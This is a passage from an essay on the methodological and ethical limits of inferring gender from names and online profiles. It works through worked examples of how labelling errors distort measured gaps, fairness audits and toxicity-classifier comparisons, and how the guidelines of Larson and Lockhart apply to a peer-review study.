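Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the people a voter file would miss in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*. They began with about two million Twitter users who had tweeted about Covid-19 and listed pronouns in their profiles. They sampled up to 600 users from each of the eight largest pronoun groups and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user. The table shows six of the groups.

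| Pronouns | Users in the source data | Median likes | Median retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1,194,565 | 2.43 | 0.19 |
| he | 461,264 | 2.51 | 0.15 |
| he/they | 77,951 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| she/he/they | 20,882 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| they/xe | 1,312 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| he/they/xe | 1,015 | 1.11 | 0.05 |

Whether men or women rank higher again depends on whether one counts likes or retweets. The other groups have lower figures more consistently. However, the rank correlation between a group's size and the attention its members got was modest, at a little over 0.2 for likes and retweets and 0.36 for followers. Dorn and colleagues did not adjust for users' age, occupation or subject matter, any of which might explain part of the difference.

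How much people tweet could also explain some of it, but the two versions of the paper differ on this point. The 2023 version describes binary and non-binary groups as about equally active. In the 2024 version, Dorn and colleagues describe non-binary users as less active, although the data are the same. The median number of tweets was highest in the "he/they" group and lowest in the "they/xe" group, which gives little support to a general claim about non-binary users.

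The researchers counted anyone who listed pronouns other than "she" or "he" as non-binary. This includes all 158,025 "she/they" users, some of whom are presumably women, and leaves out non-binary people who list "she/her". By this definition, 19% of the users in the source data were non-binary, compared with 0.8% of the scholars whom Lockhart and colleagues surveyed. Twitter users differ from scholars, but a gap this large suggests that people who list pronouns are not representative of those who don't.

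Counts in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence* (Tucker and Jones, 2023) imply that users who list pronouns are also a small minority, about 5% of active US accounts in the first half of 2022. They had tweeted more and had older accounts than other users. Their profiles more often contained words about left-wing politics and sexual identity, and less often words about religion, sport, finance and right-wing politics. A study limited to them will therefore miss most conservative and religious users. It will also miss non-binary people who keep their gender private, whose experience online may be quite different.

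Tucker and Jones found that people with pronouns in their profiles were disproportionately connected to each other. The attention that Dorn and colleagues measured may therefore depend partly on the size of these social circles. If so, a rare pronoun group could get fewer likes without anyone treating its members worse.

### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Even if a study includes the right people, wrong labels will usually make the difference between two groups look smaller. Suppose men's posts get 10 likes on average and women's get 14, and that 90% of the people in each predicted group belong there. The other 10% of each group come from the opposite gender, so the averages the researcher sees are

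predicted men: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 10.4

predicted women: 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6

The observed gap is 3.2 likes instead of 4. More generally, if the precision of the two labels is a and b,

observed gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

If both labels have 90% precision, the measured gap is 0.8 times the true gap. A researcher who knows the precision can divide by this factor to recover the true gap. If both labels were right only half the time, the measured gap would be zero, however large the true gap was.

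The factor can differ between groups within one study. Genderize's error rates for Chinese scholars are 13% for men and 43% for women. With equal numbers of men and women, these rates give a precision of 67% for the label "man" and 81% for "woman", and a factor of 0.48. For the whole sample, the factor is about 0.93. If the true gap between men and women were the same everywhere, it would look about half as large among Chinese scholars as in the whole sample, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Chinese science is more equal.

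The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome, meaning that women the program mislabels get as many likes on average as other women, and likewise for men. This assumption is often doubtful. A text-based predictor tends to mislabel women who write about politics or sport, and posts on those subjects may attract more attention than other posts. Bamman and colleagues also found that people whose language did not match their label had different contacts, which could affect who likes their posts.

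In the next table, the true averages are still 10 and 14, there are 100 men and 100 women, and the program mislabels ten of each. Only the popularity of the ten mislabelled women changes.

| Average likes of the mislabelled women | Predicted men | Predicted women | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 |
| 34 | 12.4 | 11.6 | −0.8 |

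The study exaggerates the gap if the mislabelled women are unpopular, and finds that men are ahead if those women are popular enough. The classifier is 90% accurate in every row, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which situation applies. To find out, they must learn the true gender of a sample of users and compare the outcomes of those the program labelled correctly with the outcomes of those it mislabelled.

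Errors can also distort results about traits other than gender. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using inferred gender in a regression alongside other traits. Genderize was wrong more often about people with disabilities and people who are not straight. A regression that included both inferred gender and disability could therefore attribute part of the effect of one to the other.

Non-binary people are too few to change a comparison of men and women much, just as they hardly affect a classifier's accuracy. But a study that leaves them out produces no findings about them, and readers can't tell from its results that anyone was omitted.

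### Fairness measures with two groups

The same problem affects audits that check whether a system treats people fairly. A common measure, demographic parity, compares how often members of different groups receive some benefit:

gap = share of women who receive it − share of men who receive it

The share of non-binary people does not appear in this formula, so it cannot affect the result. Using a classifier that assigns non-binary people to the two groups hardly helps. Suppose a platform has 4,960 men, 4,960 women and 80 non-binary users, and shows a job advertisement to 10% of the men, 10% of the women and none of the non-binary users. If the auditor's program labels all 80 as women and makes no other mistake, it will calculate that the advertisement reached 10% of the men and 496 of 5,040 "women", or 9.84%. The complete exclusion of non-binary users then appears as a 0.16 percentage point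 disadvantage for women.

Dorn and colleagues ran the tweets they had collected through Detoxify, a program that scores how abusive a text is, and counted those scoring above 0.9 out of 1 as highly toxic.

| Pronouns | Tweets rated highly toxic | Tweets containing profanity |
|---|---|---|
| she | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| he | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| they | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| he/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

Detoxify flagged tweets by "they" users about one and a half times as often as tweets by "he" users, although the "they" users swore less. A platform that hides or removes posts with high scores would therefore hide or remove more of theirs. An auditor who compared only "she" and "he" users would find a gap of 0.4 points and probably pass the program.

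Dorn and colleagues suspect that Detoxify mistakes the language of queer communities for abuse, and they cite research that found a similar problem with posts by drag queens. Nobody checked whether the flagged tweets were abusive, so some of the difference between groups may be real. The share of tweets flagged is also uncertain, because the paper's text puts it below 1% for every group, which contradicts the table. The order of the groups is the same in both.

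Auditors could instead compare each group with the overall rate, which would expose the platform in the invented example. They would need to know which users are non-binary, and having few such users would limit what they could detect. If the platform showed the advertisement to 10% of everyone, about eight of the 80 non-binary users should see it. Finding none would be very unlikely by chance. Finding four or fewer would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so an auditor could easily miss a system that halved non-binary users' chance of seeing the advertisement.

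*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a paper on using names as proxies for gender and race, includes among the possible harms hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to understand or explain what is happening to them. A missing category in an audit seems a mild version of this. Non-binary users may notice that they never see certain advertisements, but they can't cite a statistic to show it, because the audit that should have produced one had no category for them.

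### The case for inference

Despite these problems, inference is sometimes the only way to discover that a system treats men and women differently. The clearest case is bibliometric research, which studies patterns in publications. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agree that asking people is more accurate and more respectful, but consider inference unavoidable in large studies of historical publications. Many of the people who wrote those publications are dead, and databases seldom have current addresses for the rest.

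*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* takes a similar view of present-day researchers. Its 2026 indicators rely on names because a survey at that scale would not be feasible and universities' staff records are neither open nor consistently linked to publications. The indicators describe whole research communities, which is more defensible than using the labels to describe individuals.

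A year after the 2018 benchmark, Mihaljević and Santamaría took a different position in a paper with two colleagues. As Lockhart and colleagues report, the paper concluded that gender-inclusive bibliometric research is possible only without names or photographs as proxies. The two positions are compatible if one accepts that some questions about the past can be answered only for men and women. I think that is better than having no answer, provided the study states this limitation.

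In online advertising, the platform decides who sees an advertisement, and advertisers see only totals for that audience. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by gender and race even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, describes how this work helped lead to a US Department of Justice lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to introduce a system to reduce such bias.

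Those audits used public voter lists, which record race in only a few American states. Auditors elsewhere have to infer race or abandon the audit. A later study in this line of research found that differences in qualifications could not explain the skew in who was shown job advertisements. This is strong evidence of discrimination in hiring that job seekers are unlikely to notice, since they rarely know which vacancies an algorithm did not show them.

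### Correcting an audit for inference error

Imana and colleagues wanted to know what happens to such an audit when the labels are inferred. They worked on race, but they expect the method to extend to gender. The auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, half Black and half White. One is neutral and the other is for something like a job that the platform may prefer to show to White users. Running them together rules out other explanations, such as one group spending more time online that day. The measure is

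skew = Black share of viewers of the neutral advertisement − Black share of viewers of the job advertisement

Suppose the platform delivers the job advertisement to Black users at 87% of the normal rate and to White users at 113%. With correct labels, Black users make up 50% of the neutral advertisement's viewers and 43.5% of the job advertisement's viewers, a skew of 6.5 percentage points.

The researchers then used data on 100,000 North Carolina voters to measure the errors of a standard method that predicts race from surname and location. At the usual threshold, about half of the people it labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled White were Black. According to the researchers' formula, these error rates would make a true skew of 6.5 points appear as about 2.2. With about 650 viewers per advertisement, the true skew would be statistically significant but the measured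 one would not, so an auditor would wrongly clear the platform.

To correct for this, the auditor uses the number of viewers with each label and the known error rates to work out the overall delivery rate and the size of the skew. The auditor then estimates how many Black and White people really saw each advertisement and repeats the test. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected audit detected skew that the uncorrected audit missed when the platform delivered to Black users at about 74% to 92% of the normal rate.

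If inferred labels shrink a skew to a third of its size, the correction multiplies the measured difference by three, including any part of it that is due to chance. Unless the significance test allows for this, it will too often find skew where there is none. The simulations could not expose this weakness because Imana and colleagues simulated expected numbers of viewers without random variation. They also leave the variability of inference errors to future work. Until someone has tested this, it would be safer to treat a corrected finding as a reason to investigate than as proof of discrimination.

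A corrected audit by gender would still compare only two groups. In the study of race, people who were neither Black nor White counted only as a source of error. A gender audit built the same way could get better at detecting bias against women and still be unable to detect bias against non-binary people.

### What the alternatives cost

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American digital rights organisation, divides the ways of measuring real people's demographics for fairness checks into asking them and observing or inferring the information. Both approaches have drawbacks, and CDT stresses that handling the data responsibly matters as much as the method.

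Asking people gives the best information about identity, but many won't answer. The Lockhart survey had a 14% response rate, even after up to two reminders. The researchers also discarded 16 hostile responses, such as those giving "Apache helicopter" as a gender. These were a tiny share of the 19,924 responses, but counting them as non-binary would have enlarged the non-binary group by more than a tenth.

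The wording of the question also matters. Larson points out that "other" can seem insulting and that a long list may alert participants that the study is about gender. An open text box avoids these problems but leaves the researcher to sort the answers. Larson's law students gave eight different labels, including "F", "Fem" and "Cis Male". He grouped them into "Gender F" and "Gender M" and admits that the result was still binary. A fixed list with "non-binary" and a space for self-description, as in the Lockhart survey, seems a reasonable compromise. Large surveys have begun to revise their questions. Albaugh, Harell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Transgender and Nonbinary Identities in Online Surveys*, evaluated changes that the Canadian Election Study made between 2019 and 2021.

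Aggregate estimates avoid labelling individuals and can be more accurate, as Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) showed for race in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*. A commercial voter file that gave each person the most probable label counted 28% fewer Black voters in North Carolina than had identified themselves as Black. Part of the error came from poor probabilities and part from the labelling rule, which favours large groups. Adding up the probabilities removes the second part. This matters even more for a very small group. If a model gave each of 10,000 people a 1% chance of being non-binary, the rule would label none of them non-binary, while the probabilities would add up to 100 people. But that total is accurate only if the 1% is, and current name data provide no basis for it. A platform also cannot use a total to decide how to address a particular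 customer.

Leaving uncertain names unlabelled reduces the number of wrong labels, but it excludes some groups more than others, such as people with Chinese names. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026), a test of three commercial tools, found the same problem for Asian countries more generally. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools should at least distinguish names they have no data on from names that both men and women often have, since some people choose an ambiguous name to avoid being classified by gender.

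Inferred gender may reflect how others see a person rather than how that person identifies, which makes inference better suited to studies of perceived gender, such as the one by the StackOverflow researchers. Shugars suggests that hand coding may suit such studies best. Lagos (2019) compared the gender that listeners inferred from people's voices with the gender those people reported, and used the mismatches to measure misgendering and its relationship to health. The results of studies of perceived gender concern perceptions only, so researchers have to avoid writing "women" when they mean "people whom others took for women".

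Researchers lose nothing by dropping the gender variable if gender is irrelevant to their question. Larson wants them to resist asking whether women and men responded differently just because the data are there. But removing gender from a company's records does not by itself make its system fair. An advertising algorithm can learn substitutes for a trait it never receives, as Imana and colleagues note about race. Without gender data, the company would find it much harder to discover this.

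### The guidelines applied to a study of peer review

Larson offers four guidelines for research that uses gender. Researchers should state their theory of gender, use gender only when the question requires it, explain how they assigned each label, and respect the difficulties people may have in stating their own gender. Lockhart and colleagues propose five principles for inference from names:

1. Refuse to infer gender where theory or ethics does not justify it.
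2. Use inference for questions about how others perceive people, because that is what it measures.
3. Adapt it to the population under study, using expert knowledge of its names.
4. Limit it to groups for which it is accurate.
5. Report totals rather than individual labels, and check them against a survey of the same population.

An example from the Lockhart article shows that the fourth and fifth principles are harder to follow than they look. Peng and colleagues studied whether leading journals treat manuscripts differently when the authors have East Asian rather than British names. Suppose another team wants to add gender to test whether reviewers reject women's manuscripts more often. It has names and decisions for 12,000 past submissions, but no record of anyone's gender.

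The study clearly needs data on gender, so the team must next specify which kind. If the reviewers saw the authors' names, the team can study perceived gender, and inferring it from names suits the question. Asking a sample of reviewers how they read the names would be better than relying on birth records. Many reviewers will not know whether "Zhang Wei" is a man or a woman. "Unclear" is the correct label for such names here, though it would be missing data in a study of identity, and the team can compare how these manuscripts fare.

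If the reviewers did not see the names, they could not have reacted to them. Any gap would have to come from something else, such as subject or seniority. The first principle then applies, so the team would need the authors' own answers about their gender and should not infer it from names.

Under the fourth principle, the team would leave out Chinese authors if it were studying identity, because the tools are so often wrong about Chinese women. That would protect the study's accuracy but remove the women who might face bias on two grounds. Surveying those authors would be slower but would address the problem directly. The fifth principle is difficult to apply because a simple comparison of acceptance rates ignores differences between fields, and adjusting for them normally requires a regression with a label for each manuscript. Lockhart and colleagues' objection to labelling individual manuscripts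 is weaker when the label records what reviewers perceive, because it no longer stands in for the author's identity. The team should still publish its labelling procedure, the share of unclear names and the agreement between raters.

None of this would show how non-binary authors fare. The journal could add an optional question about gender to its submission form, with space for people to describe themselves, and keep the answers from reviewers. If 0.8% of 12,000 new manuscripts had a non-binary author, that would be about 96 manuscripts. With an acceptance rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the journal could detect only a large difference. If only 14% of authors answered, the number would fall to about 13, which is too few for a useful acceptance rate, and publishing one might identify someone. The journal would probably learn more by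 interviewing those authors, if they were willing.
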